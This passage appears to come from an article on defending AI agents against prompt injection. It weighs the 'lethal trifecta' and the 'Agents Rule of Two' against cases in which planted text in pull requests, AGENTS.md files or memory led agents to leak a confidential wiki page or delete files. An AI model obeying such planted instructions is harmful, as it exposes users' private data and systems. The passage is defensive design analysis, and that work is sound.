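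Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three may be able to steal the data. Willison advises removing at least one, since no filter is reliable enough to make the combination safe. The attack on Azure DevOps needed all three: the confidential wiki page, the stranger's pull request description and the ability to post a comment.

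Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends the idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check.

Eljan Mahammadli at Polygraf AI made a similar argument in response to the AI Now Institute's report. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the flaw is combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in a single process protected only by a safety classifier. He therefore rejects the conclusion that AI agents are unsuitable for defensive security work.

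These rules have the advantage that a team can apply them without knowing any attack success rate. There are several objections to them:

- The trifecta is about theft. TrojanForge's payloads also deleted files, which requires no way to send information out. Meta's version covers this better because its third property includes making changes.
- Two properties can be enough for serious harm. Willison has objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do damage without any private data. Cline's triage job, which could alter the release job's cache, came close to this case.
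- A normal coding agent has all three properties. It reads other people's code, runs on a machine with credentials and can use the network. The Rule of Two then falls back on supervision, and developers who supervise agents all day get tired of prompts.
- Sessions are not sealed from one another. An AGENTS.md file carried planted instructions between OpenAI's two Codex runs, and a planted memory can do the same.

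The last objection suggests that a team should count the properties across every session that shares files, caches or memory with the agent, and treat anything an earlier session wrote after reading a stranger's text as untrusted input. By that count, OpenAI's workflow had all three properties, although neither run was meant to have all three.
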